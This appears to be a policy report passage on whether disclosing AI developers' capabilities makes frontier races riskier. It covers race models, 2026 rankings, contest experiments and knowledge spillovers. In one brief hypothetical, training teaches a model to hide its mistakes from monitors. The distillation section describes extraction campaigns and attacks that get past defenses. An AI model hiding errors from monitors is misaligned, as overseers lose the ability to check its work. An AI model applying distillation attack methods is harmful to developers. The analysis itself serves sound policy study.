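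Finally, make both capabilities public. The leader's safety is now equal to the gap, up to a maximum of 1. Small gaps are more common than large ones: the probability density of a gap of size d is 1 − d/2. The leader causes a disaster with probability 1 − d when d is below 1, and never when it is above 1. Multiplying the two and adding up over all gaps from 0 to 1 gives

∫ (1 − d)(1 − d/2) dd = 1 − 3/4 + 1/6 = 5/12.

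The general formulas in the paper give the same three results: 0, 1/3 and 5/12. Four fifths of the rise comes from teams learning their own capability. A developer learns that from its own tests and experiments, and no disclosure law affects it. Only the remaining fifth, from 33.3 to 41.7 percent, comes from learning about the rival.

That average combines large effects in both directions. Suppose the two teams' capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7. If each team knows only its own, the leader chooses a safety of 0.9 and the chance of disaster is 10 percent. If both are public, the leader sees a gap of 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent. But if the weaker team's capability is only 0.6, the leader sees a gap of 1.2, and publication lowers the chance of disaster from 10 percent to zero.

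In this example, publication makes the race more dangerous whenever the weaker team has more than half the stronger team's capability, which is true of exactly half of all pairs. The extra twelfth arises entirely because safety has an upper limit. A leader with a gap of 1 already takes every precaution, so a wider gap cannot make it safer. Without that limit, the increases and decreases in danger would cancel out.

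### When the same formulas favor disclosure

Armstrong and colleagues describe their finding as an information hazard, a case in which true information does harm, but they note that it does not always hold. The table applies their formulas to four cases. The highest possible capability is µ, and when it is large, differences in capability matter more for winning than differences in safety.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
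|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

In the third case, publishing capabilities cuts the probability of disaster by about 14 percentage points. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take large risks, and with µ at 1 the winner itself is often weak. Publication lets a leader with a gap of just 0.5 take every precaution, because enmity is mild. (The public figure is the same as in the first case because it depends only on the ratio of µ to e.)

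The number of teams matters far more than disclosure in the fourth case. When information is public, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 41.7 to 67.2 percent. With five teams, disclosure adds only half a percentage point.

### Adding luck to the race

In this model, even a lead of one thousandth of a point guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps capability, safety and enmity, but a higher score only makes victory more likely. The paper is about two states building a dangerous military technology, though the mathematics does not require the competitors to be states.

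They use a logistic contest function, an S-shaped curve that turns a lead into a chance of winning. For a team ahead by L points of c − s, the chance is

1 / (1 + exp(−mL)).

The parameter m, decisiveness, measures how reliably a small lead brings victory. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time at m = 1, 77 percent at m = 6 and 98 percent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins and the model becomes the older model.

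Decisiveness, m, determines how much a team can gain by cutting safety. The general case needs a computer, but the case of two equally capable teams that know they are level can be worked out by hand. If one team cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, because the curve's slope at the midpoint is m/4. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s when both teams have the same safety, s. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/2, as before, because it would have won half the time anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = 2/(m × e). With e = 1, two level teams choose a safety of 0.1 at m = 20 and about 0.33 at m = 6. At m = 2 or below, they choose total safety, because luck matters so much that cutting safety is not worth the risk.

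In this setting, publishing capabilities leads teams that discover they are far apart to compete less, but leads teams that discover they are close to cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect outweighs the second except when decisiveness is high, so public information is usually less risky than private information. For the values they chart (µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9), public information becomes riskier at m = 6.

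The case for publishing capabilities is stronger when luck plays a large part in who wins, because a weak team that knows only its own capability can still hope that its rival is weak too, so it keeps taking risks and sometimes wins. As cutting corners becomes less rewarding, competitors raise their safety quickly if capabilities are public, even when they are closely matched, and more slowly if they cannot see each other's capabilities.

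The hazard can also be small when decisiveness is high. For the same charted values, the older model's formulas give a probability of disaster of about 49.5 percent whether capabilities are private or public. So the harm from publication, which appears at more moderate values of m, must shrink to almost nothing at the extreme. The paper's condition for public information to be riskier at that extreme is too strict. At e = 1 it requires µ above 3, but the worked example already shows a hazard at µ = 2.

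Luck also means that a team far behind does not always give up. With e = 1 and m = 3, two level teams each choose a safety of 0.67, so the probability of disaster is one in three. If one team is ahead by a full point, its lead allows it to choose total safety, while the laggard drops to 0.43 and takes more risk than before. The probability of disaster still falls to about one in eight, because the leader is completely safe and the laggard wins only 22 percent of the time.

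That result depends on the losing team doing no harm. In an extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let both competitors' safety choices affect the risk, and the race becomes more dangerous under every assumption about information. In the worked example with two uninformed teams, the probability of disaster rises from zero to one half if both teams' safety choices count equally. This extension fits AI companies better because several run powerful systems at the same time, and an accident at any of them could do harm.

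### The historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, without showing the missiles. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible evidence of a large Soviet lead might have discouraged the United States from doing so. The launch of the Sputnik satellite the same year revealed that the two countries were close, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months.

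These cases come from another field, and the authors chose them to illustrate a model they had already built. The missile case also fits the model only partly. The model implies that a large, visible lead should calm a race. But by the authors' own account, the United States learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union only 4, and it still built up to more than 1,000 by 1965.

They also use the atomic bomb to show how decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve. Scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and governments could see that more money would bring a bomb closer. Funding rose steeply, while caution and openness declined.

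### How close the leading developers are in 2026

The leading companies' best models are close in capability, and the lead often passes from one company to another. Epoch AI counts 17 models that held the top score on its Capabilities Index between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for 352 days, and no model since has led for 100 days.

These figures count every change in the top model, including changes within one company, so they exaggerate how often the lead passes between companies. GPT-5, for instance, lost the top position after 61 days when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro. Epoch also treats any higher score as a new lead, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

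The margin between leading models is often small. In Epoch's table from mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 161.0, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost completely. In June, ProPakistani had reported the opposite order, with Claude Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. Epoch recalculates its scores from time to time, and a recalculation reversed the lead. Epoch measured the frontier advancing by about 15 points a year, so a 0.3-point lead is about a week of progress.

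Other companies were further back. Google's best model in the same table, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 155.1 points, and Meta's Muse Spark had 154.6. Those gaps of 6 to 7 points equal about five months of progress at the same pace, though both models were older than GPT-5.5 Pro.

The order has changed again since then. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published a new version of its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, and Google was third among the companies with 50. Soon afterwards, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead with 59, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic then regained the lead with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. These changes took about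 a month, and a single release moved Google from eight points behind Anthropic to one point ahead.

A different measure gives a different order. Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first for the week of 16 to 22 November with 1527 points, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Meta's Muse Wonder had 1511 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 1506, while Claude Fable 5.2 was only seventh. A gap of 16 points on Arena's scale means that users would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 52 times in 100. Arena measures what users like, so its scores are weaker evidence of capability. But they do show that rivals receive conflicting signals about who is ahead, whereas theoretical models of the race assume a single gap that everyone can see.

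Developers further back may be losing ground. In the October index, the best open-weight model, whose developer had promised to let anyone download its weights, was 12 points behind the leader, compared with 3 under the previous version of the index. Part of the increase may come from the new tests, since more than half of the new index relies on questions or answers that developers cannot see.

The rankings also leave out internal models, so companies whose released models are a week apart could be much further apart internally.

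### Which case fits frontier AI

The gap is how far apart the competitors are, and decisiveness (m) is how much that gap matters. The rankings are good evidence that the top two or three companies are close, but much weaker evidence about decisiveness.

A company that is slightly ahead today is often behind two months later. This doesn't necessarily mean that decisiveness is low, because the lead can change hands without any luck. If two laboratories progressed at the same steady rate and each released a model every four months, two months apart, they would swap the lead every two months, and every swap would be predictable.

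Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one or when a race is in its final stages, and low when researchers are still searching for a method that works. By this account, decisiveness should be higher for frontier models the more their progress comes from applying more computing power to familiar methods rather than from new ideas.

The answer also depends on what the companies are competing for. If they are competing for this quarter's customers, a small lead wins some sales but the runner-up stays in business, so enmity and decisiveness are both low. If they are competing to be first with AI that can improve itself, a small lead might grow quickly, and both could be very high. Nobody appears to have estimated m for AI companies. The evidence shows at most that the leaders are nearly level, and how decisive a lead would be is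 unknown.

Publishing exact positions may change the risk little in such a race. Suppose two teams already know from public rankings that their capabilities lie within a band 0.2 wide. Only differences in capability affect who wins, so the older model's formulas apply with µ = 0.2. At e = 1, they give a disaster probability of 93.3 percent whether each team knows only its own exact position or both positions are public. Both teams have already abandoned nearly all caution because they know they are close.

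Another published score that confirms the rankings OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can already see should hardly change their caution, but news that contradicted those rankings could change it a lot. If a company that seemed far behind turned out to have an internal model as capable as the leader's, the leader would have reason to cut its testing. If the leader turned out to be a year ahead, it could be more careful without losing its lead. The state laws provide little news of that kind, except possibly the risk results in transparency reports.

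It is less certain that a company would respond to a large gap by slowing down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about rival states, models two sides with a capability gap, each of which either races or pauses. When they are nearly level, both race unless they consider a loss of control extremely harmful. When the gap is wide, a leader that fears catastrophe may pause, but a laggard that fears it less may keep racing in the hope of overtaking. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces the idea that laggards become discouraged back to economic models of research races from the 1980s. In the paper's own equilibrium with restraint, however, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. Laboratory experiments can directly test whether people slow down when they see that they are far behind.

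### What the two models leave out

Each team in these models chooses its level of safety only once. A real laboratory can watch what a rival does after each release and adjust, so a company that cuts its testing in spring may see its rival do the same by autumn. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams could lower their safety a little at a time in response to one another, but they calculate only where this process ends. A single choice also rules out promises and retaliation, so neither model can show whether companies that observe each other could agree to slow down. Answering that requires models in which firms can stop or change speed.

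The newer model has only two competitors. The older one allows any number, but assumes that they all have the same enmity and that the highest score always wins. Frontier AI has at least three companies near the top and several more behind them, and a company may mind losing to one rival much more than to another. The two-player assumption remains in later work such as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which lists it among its weaknesses.

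Capability is fixed in both models, so nobody can raise money, buy chips or hire researchers after learning that a rival is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify this by arguing that such races are too short for states to increase their budgets greatly. But AI companies raise new money every year, and the models leave out any effect of disclosure on fundraising, including the chance that investors abandon a company once they see how far behind it is. The models also leave out the possibility that a laggard catches up by learning technical information from what the leader publishes.

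Neither model measures speed in months. A higher score means only that a team finishes before its rival. In the worked example, the winner's average score rises from 2/3 when each team knows only its own capability to 3/4 when both capabilities are public. The winner's safety falls by the same 1/12, because a team can go faster only by being less careful. If total safety took a year longer than no safety at all, publication would bring the finish forward by one month on average. The year is an illustrative assumption, since neither paper estimates how much time safety adds for an AI developer.

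## What happens in experiments and contests when competitors see the score

Researchers have put people into small races and contests, with money at stake, to see how they behave when they know where a rival stands. One experiment imitated an AI race and let players trade safety for speed, but it always showed them the score. Other studies compared contests with and without a visible score, but did not let players trade safety for speed. None of these studies observed AI companies or directly tested whether publishing competitors' positions makes them less careful.

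### A race between safe and unsafe development

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied won 50 points each.

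Players also earned more in each round by choosing Unsafe. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If one chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything. Players who tied faced the same risk, but losers did not.

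A single Unsafe choice could raise a player's average score substantially. In a nine-round race in the 90 percent group, against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins by half a step and earns 110.4 points, but has a 10 percent risk of losing them, so the average is 99.4 points. In the formal models' terms, this race was as decisive as possible, because the smallest lead won the whole prize.

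Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, even though a player who chose Unsafe and won had a 33 percent chance of a setback in one group and a 51 percent chance in the other. Appetite for risk, measured by which of six gambles participants picked, did not significantly predict who chose Unsafe. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than the other groups.

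Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to copy their opponent's last move. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. For example, a player with a 45 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would have about a 66 percent chance after an Unsafe one.

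Imitation may not explain all of this pattern. A player who habitually chooses Unsafe may provoke the opponent into choosing it too, then keep choosing it, so that the opponent's last move predicts the player's next one without causing it. The researchers describe the link as an association. It was weaker, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, in the type of analysis they had planned in advance, which accounts for lasting differences between pairs.

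The evidence is even weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded players' first moves. The estimates go the other way among players who had just chosen Unsafe, with those who were ahead somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

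Throughout the race, players could see their opponent's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position. No group played without this information, so the experiment does not measure the effect of disclosure. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency as one way to relieve the pressure to match unsafe behavior, but did not test it. If players copy what they see, transparency could also spread a rival's unsafe behavior.

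### Prediction contests with a public leaderboard

Contests offer better evidence on visibility because researchers can compare what happens with and without a public leaderboard. In theory, a leaderboard could raise or lower effort. A player who sees that they are far behind may quit, when they might otherwise have kept trying. But a player who is satisfied with a good score may see that it isn't enough to win and go back to work.

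*Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall 2020, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2021) measured these effects on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Kaggle scores each entry as soon as it arrives and shows the score to everyone. The paper used records from 57 contests, with an average prize of about $30,500 and an average of 894 teams.

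Teams that fell further behind the best score were more likely to give up, though the distance made almost no difference among the quarter of teams with the highest scores. When someone raised the top score sharply, the total number of entries fell by about 2 percent, but teams that went on to finish in the top ten submitted about 5 percent more. The 5 percent figure probably overstates how much the higher score encouraged those teams, since submitting more entries helps a team reach the top ten.

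All 57 contests had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall had to estimate what would have happened without one. They built a model in which players, after every entry, weigh the effort of another attempt against how much it would improve their chance of winning. They fitted the model to each contest, then solved it again with players who could see only their own scores. On average, the leaderboard increased the number of entries by 21 percent and the best score by 1.7 percent. Most of the extra entries came from stronger players.

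The effect varied a good deal between contests. In about a fifth of them, the model predicted a lower best score with the leaderboard than without it. The leaderboard increased effort most in contests where an entry cost a lot relative to the prize, and where the strongest players' scores varied widely, so that the lead changed often.

The researchers also ran an experiment that did not depend on the model. They divided 220 students among 44 contests, each with a $50 gift card prize, and gave them ten days to solve a simple prediction problem. Half of the contests, chosen at random, had a leaderboard. These received about 39 entries on average, compared with about 8 in the others, and their best scores were significantly higher.

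This difference is large, but seeing rivals' scores may explain only part of it. Students in the contests without a leaderboard also did not know how well their own entries had done, whereas AI developers always have their own test results. In the fitted model, players see their own scores in both cases, so it comes closer to measuring what disclosure adds, though it relies on more assumptions.

### Experiments in which secrecy produced more effort

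*Public Leaderboard Feedback in Innovation Contests* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2019) reports a laboratory version of this comparison, with the opposite result. Two players each received $10 and had ten chances to pay $1 for a random quality score. The player with the highest single score won another $10. In some contests players saw only their own scores, and in others they also saw the top score. Players put in more effort, and the winning score was higher, when they saw only their own scores.

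The mathematics of the game shows why. Without a leaderboard, a player's best strategy is to keep paying for attempts until their top score passes 12.16, and each attempt has about a one-in-five chance of doing that. With a leaderboard, the best choice depends on the current top score. In the last period, both players should pay if the top score is below about 6.4, only the player who is behind should pay if it is between 6.4 and 18.4, and neither should pay if it is higher.

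Suppose the players enter the last period with scores of 10 and 5. Without a leaderboard, both pay for another attempt. With one, the leader sees that the rival is behind and saves the dollar. If the scores are 20 and 5, seeing the leaderboard also leads the weaker player to give up. A leaderboard can also increase effort. A player with a score of 13 would normally stop, but will try again on learning that the rival has 15. The theory predicts that the leaderboard reduces total effort over the whole contest, and the experimental results largely matched this prediction. Leaders reduced their effort more than followers did, and both tried less as the top score rose.

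The laboratory result may differ from Kaggle's because the two laboratory players had the same chance of a good score on every attempt, while Kaggle's teams differed widely in skill. On Kaggle, strong players can see from the leaderboard that they need to do more, and Lemus and Marshall found that these players submitted most of the extra entries. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

*Experimenting with contests for experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) tested another kind of contest, where players did not know whether success was possible. Here too, contests that kept every player's successes and failures private did better than contests that published them, whether the winner took the whole prize or several players shared it. Hudja and colleagues explain that when players see others fail, they begin to doubt that the problem has a solution. AI companies mostly announce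 successes, which show rivals that something can be done. Publishing successes might well encourage effort, but the experiment does not settle that.

Hudja and colleagues cite two other laboratory studies, by Kuhnen and Tymula (2012) and Ludwig and Lünser (2012), in which feedback changed the timing of people's effort but not the total. *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026), a theoretical paper, finds that an organizer who wants the most effort would withhold feedback early on and later reveal each success immediately.

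Followers do not always try harder than leaders. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports an experiment in which both players always had complete information. Players made the most effort when they were level, less when they were ahead and the least when they were behind. In a patent race, a player advances toward a target by accumulating knowledge, so a follower has to make up the whole gap. In the contest that Hudja and colleagues ran, one lucky attempt could overtake any lead. That difference may explain why followers kept trying in that contest but reduced their effort in the patent race. Like the AI race experiment, however, the patent race experiment did not vary what players could see.

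### Secrecy and deception in AI race games

Role-playing games resemble the politics of frontier AI more closely but provide much weaker evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports the impressions of three people who had run 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising between 2020 and 2024. In each session, teams played governments and technology companies racing to develop extremely powerful AI.

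Players constantly tried to find out what their rivals were hiding. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in the games. Companies often told governments that safety came first while giving it low priority internally. When teams agreed to slow down, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Governments usually reacted late. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, despite widespread secrecy.

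These are the facilitators' recollections rather than counts of what players did, and the game's rules may have encouraged some of the behavior. The facilitators also did not compare games with and without mandatory disclosure. Their account illustrates how a developer's public statements about safety can differ from its conduct, but it cannot show how often this happens at real companies or whether a disclosure law would reduce it.

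### What carries over to frontier AI

Frontier development differs from these settings in ways that affect both effort and caution. The table compares it with three of them.

| Setting | Prize | Rivals | Cost of effort | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI race experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han | 100 points (£2) for the winner | One | None; Unsafe even pays more in each round | The winner may lose all earnings from the race |
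| Kaggle contests, Lemus and Marshall | About $30,500 on average | 893 other teams on average | About $171 per entry, by the researchers' estimate | None |
| Laboratory contest, Hudja and colleagues | $10 for the winner | One | $1 per attempt | None |
| Frontier AI | Revenue, investment and influence, some of which goes to runners-up | A few close rivals and several further behind | Large spending on chips, data centers and staff | An accident could harm rivals and the public |

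The experiments do not establish whether a visible score would make AI companies work harder, because the effect varied from one contest to another. Frontier AI resembles the Kaggle contests where leaderboards increased effort most in one respect: the leader changes often. But a Kaggle team can quit easily, while an AI company that has already paid for its data centers has strong reasons to keep using them, so it is less likely to quit when it learns it is behind.

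Even if the 21 percent increase on Kaggle applied to AI companies, it would greatly overstate the effect of a disclosure law. That increase is the difference between having a complete leaderboard and having none, whereas a disclosure law only adds to what AI companies already know about one another.

The leaderboard studies also provide almost no evidence about how seeing the score affects caution, because an extra Kaggle entry doesn't endanger anyone and a team can't get ahead by skipping a safety test. At most, the results are evidence about how fast the frontier advances and how quickly others catch up.

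Only the AI race experiment let players choose between safety and speed, and in it a setback cost the winner money but harmed nobody else. An AI company would bear only part of the damage from a serious accident, so it has less reason to be careful than the players did. But it could also lose far more than £2, and its employees, customers and regulators may object to reckless behavior. The 56 percent rate of Unsafe choices is therefore not a guide to how often an AI company would cut corners.

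The tendency to match an opponent's conduct is more likely to carry over to AI companies. Fernández Domingos and Han note that people often use similar matching strategies in experiments on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Companies have more time to think than players in an online game, but they also watch their competitors and have reason to respond.

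However, a company can match a rival's conduct only if it can see it. Players in the experiment learned after every round whether their opponent had chosen Safe or Unsafe. A benchmark ranking shows how far a rival has advanced, but not how much testing it skipped to get there. The safety frameworks that the state laws require are closer to what the players saw, although they describe a company's rules rather than each decision it makes.

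## How published reports can pass on technical knowledge

A public score shows a developer how far ahead its rival is, but the rival's technical report might also help the developer build a better model. The developer could learn that a result is possible, which line of research produced it, which lines failed, or how to carry out the method. A report can reveal any one of these without the others.

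In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts that researchers had long speculated that extra computation at this stage would give models new abilities. OpenAI disclosed little about how it had built o1, but the release showed that the approach worked at scale. Four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Arbel and Tokson, who are law professors, argue that competitors shifted their efforts toward reasoning models once they knew the approach could work. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it, because DeepSeek may have begun its work before o1's release.

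In 2017, Google researchers published the design of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used the design to overtake Google. Neither company announced which other approaches had failed. A laboratory usually gains nothing by publishing its failures, so its competitors may spend months repeating them.

Knowing that a technology is possible does not always help competitors catch up. Arbel and Tokson note that the leaders in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine computer chips, have kept their advantage for decades even though everyone knows both work. That advantage depends on factories, capital and skills that engineers learn through practice. Arbel and Tokson think AI spreads more easily, through papers, access to models and researchers who change jobs. But frontier AI also needs enormous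 data centers, so a developer that knows the method may still be unable to use it.

### What rivals can learn from the required documents

The table rates the main public documents that the American state laws and the EU's AI Act require. The ratings are deductions from the legal texts, and developers may choose to publish more.

| Document | That a result is possible | Which direction worked | Which directions failed | How to do it |
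|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Little | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Testing and safeguards only |
| Transparency report | Some, for dangerous skills | Little | Perhaps some failed safeguards | Almost nothing about training |
| Redacted audit report (Illinois) | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Lapses in compliance | Almost nothing about training |
| Yearly incident report | Little | Almost nothing | Some safety failures, anonymized | Almost nothing |
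| Summary of training content (EU) | Almost nothing | Some, about broad types of data | Almost nothing | Little |

The transparency report is the most useful of these to a rival. If a developer reports that its new model can carry out a cyberattack that earlier models could not, competitors learn that such a model is possible. They might also get a hint about which direction to take if the developer mentions that the model needed special tools or many attempts. But the developer does not have to explain how it trained the model.

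A detailed technical statement may still be useless for training. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, includes the phrase "been aligned with RAND SL2". SL2 is the second of five security levels that the research organization RAND set out in 2024. The first is enough to deter hobby hackers, and the fifth should withstand the world's most capable attackers. A competitor can't build a better model from this, but a foreign intelligence service might conclude that theft is worth attempting. Stolen weights would let it run the model without understanding how Google made it. The redaction clauses in the state laws should limit this risk.

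Some of what rivals learn could make them more careful. For example, if a developer reports that a change in training taught its model to hide mistakes from its monitors, competitors could avoid that change or at least test for the problem. This spillover improves safety and may also save the competitors time.

### Why distillation depends on access to the model

Distillation can transfer much more capability than a report can. As *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) explains, a copier sends many prompts to a more powerful "teacher" model and trains its own "student" model on the answers. The copier doesn't need to know how the teacher was trained.

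How closely the student matches the teacher depends on how many questions the copier can ask and how much the teacher returns with each answer. A detailed chain of reasoning gives the student more to imitate than a one-word reply. Probabilities for the words the teacher could have produced also help, if the developer provides them.

Training a model on another model's answers, known as distillation, can be a cheap way to copy a narrow skill. *DistillGuard* (2026) describes attacks that need only a few thousand queries and cost tens of dollars. In 2023, small projects such as Stanford Alpaca and Vicuna showed that open models could gain substantial abilities this way. Developers forbid distillation in their terms of service but struggle to enforce the ban, because a query meant for distillation looks like any other. *DistillGuard* also tested defenses that alter the original model's answers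 and found them generally insufficient.

Copying at the frontier seems to take far more queries. Arbel and Tokson report Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax extracted more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Anthropic reported that such campaigns concentrated on a few valuable skills, including reasoning, coding and tool use. Anthropic has an interest in how serious the problem appears, because it says it was the victim and has urged American policymakers to disrupt Chinese distillation and restrict Chinese laboratories' access to computing power.

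If each of those 16 million exchanges contained 500 words, the copiers would have collected 8 billion words of training material. A 200-page system card at 500 words a page contains 100,000 words. The card could help a copier decide which skills to target, but public benchmarks and a few days of testing would do that as well. A law that gave many outsiders access to unreleased models would therefore create a greater risk of distillation than one that required written reports. The state laws do not require companies to open their internal models to the public or to competitors.

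### How far open-weight models lag

Developers of open-weight models are among the most visible fast followers, and their lag roughly indicates how quickly knowledge spreads. R1, an open-weight model, was publicly released four months after o1. If OpenAI had been using a working version of o1 internally for three months before releasing it, the lag in capability would have been seven months.

The measured lag also varies widely between tests, as Artificial Analysis's new index showed in October. Differences in the index's scores do not convert directly into months of lag.

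Neither measure isolates the effect of reports, because open-weight developers also learn from papers, new employees and one another's models. DeepSeek built some smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques after R1 appeared. R1 came out soon after o1, before any of the state laws on frontier models existed, so a short lag today would not show that disclosure laws had shortened it.

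These followers are mostly catching up with released models. AI Frontiers argues that an adversary who wanted to reach the frontier itself would have to steal a laboratory's internal models instead of waiting months for their release.

### A hypothetical saving in compute

A single published number can sometimes change a rival's research plans, even when the method stays secret. Suppose developer A needs 6 × 10^26 operations to train a model with a certain capability, then reads that developer B needed only 2 × 10^26. The state laws would not require B to publish that figure, so B would have done so voluntarily.

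A now knows that training can take a third as much computation. In a data center where A's training run takes 90 days, B's would take 30. But A can't tell whether B used better data, changed the model's design, distilled another model or counted its operations differently.

Training methods also improve without help from any one rival. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central rate, a threefold saving takes nearly 13 months, and across the range it takes between about eight and 22 months. A could therefore infer from B's figure that it is roughly a year behind in efficiency, and a full description of B's method might save A about a year of ordinary progress. The estimate used models released up to 2023, so the rate may have changed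 since.

How much A gains from learning only that the saving exists depends on what A believed before. Suppose A has ten possible techniques, each of which takes 2 × 10^25 operations to test. At most one of them works, and it would save 4 × 10^26 operations on the next training run. If A initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that any of them works, the first test has a 2 percent chance of success. Its expected saving is 8 × 10^24 operations, which is less than the test uses. Later tests would also be expected to save less than they use, so A doesn't search.

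Once A reads B's figure and concludes that one of the ten must work, the first test has a 10 percent chance of success. Its expected saving is 4 × 10^25, twice what the test uses, so A starts searching. The next table shows A's average saving after subtracting what the tests use.

| What A learns | Average number of tests | Net saving in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it does not search | 0 | 0 |
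| One technique works | 5.5 | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| One works, and five particular ones fail | 3 | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| One of two particular techniques works | 1.5 | 3.7 × 10^26 |
| The full method | 0 | 4.0 × 10^26 |

In this example, most of the benefit comes from learning that the saving is possible. But if A had initially thought there was an 80 percent chance that one technique worked, it would have searched anyway, and B's figure would have saved it nothing. Published proof that something is possible matters most when competitors had doubted it. Before o1, for example, some may have doubted that reasoning models would work at scale.

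### How sharing can weaken the incentive to discover

Spillovers help the company that copies, but they can make the original discovery less profitable. For example, a training technique might cost $300 million to find and earn its inventor an extra $50 million for every month that no rival has it. If rivals take nine months to catch up, the inventor earns an extra $450 million, more than the research cost. If disclosure cuts that to five months, the inventor earns $250 million and loses money on the research. A company that expected this would not look for the technique, so rivals would have nothing to copy.

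*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) examines this trade-off for AI. Bostrom, a philosopher, uses "openness" mainly to mean the prompt release of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, which goes well beyond what the state laws demand. He concludes that requiring more openness from every developer could speed up progress, by letting more people use each discovery and reducing duplicated work, or slow it down, by leading companies to invest less.

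Bostrom gives several reasons why companies would continue to invest. Copying takes time, so an inventor has a temporary advantage even when everyone can read the idea. Companies that do their own research are also better at understanding other people's. An inventor may own something that the idea makes more valuable, as when a mining company finds a new way to extract ore from its own land. A better training method may likewise benefit an AI company with large data centers, because the company can do more with its chips. Openness also helps companies recruit, because talented researchers like to publish under their own names.

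He is more confident that openness speeds progress when one developer chooses it than when a regulator imposes it on everyone, because one company's choice does not reduce every other company's expected profits. He is not certain even of this, and cites an economic model in which a philanthropist's free inventions drive out so much commercial research that growth slows.

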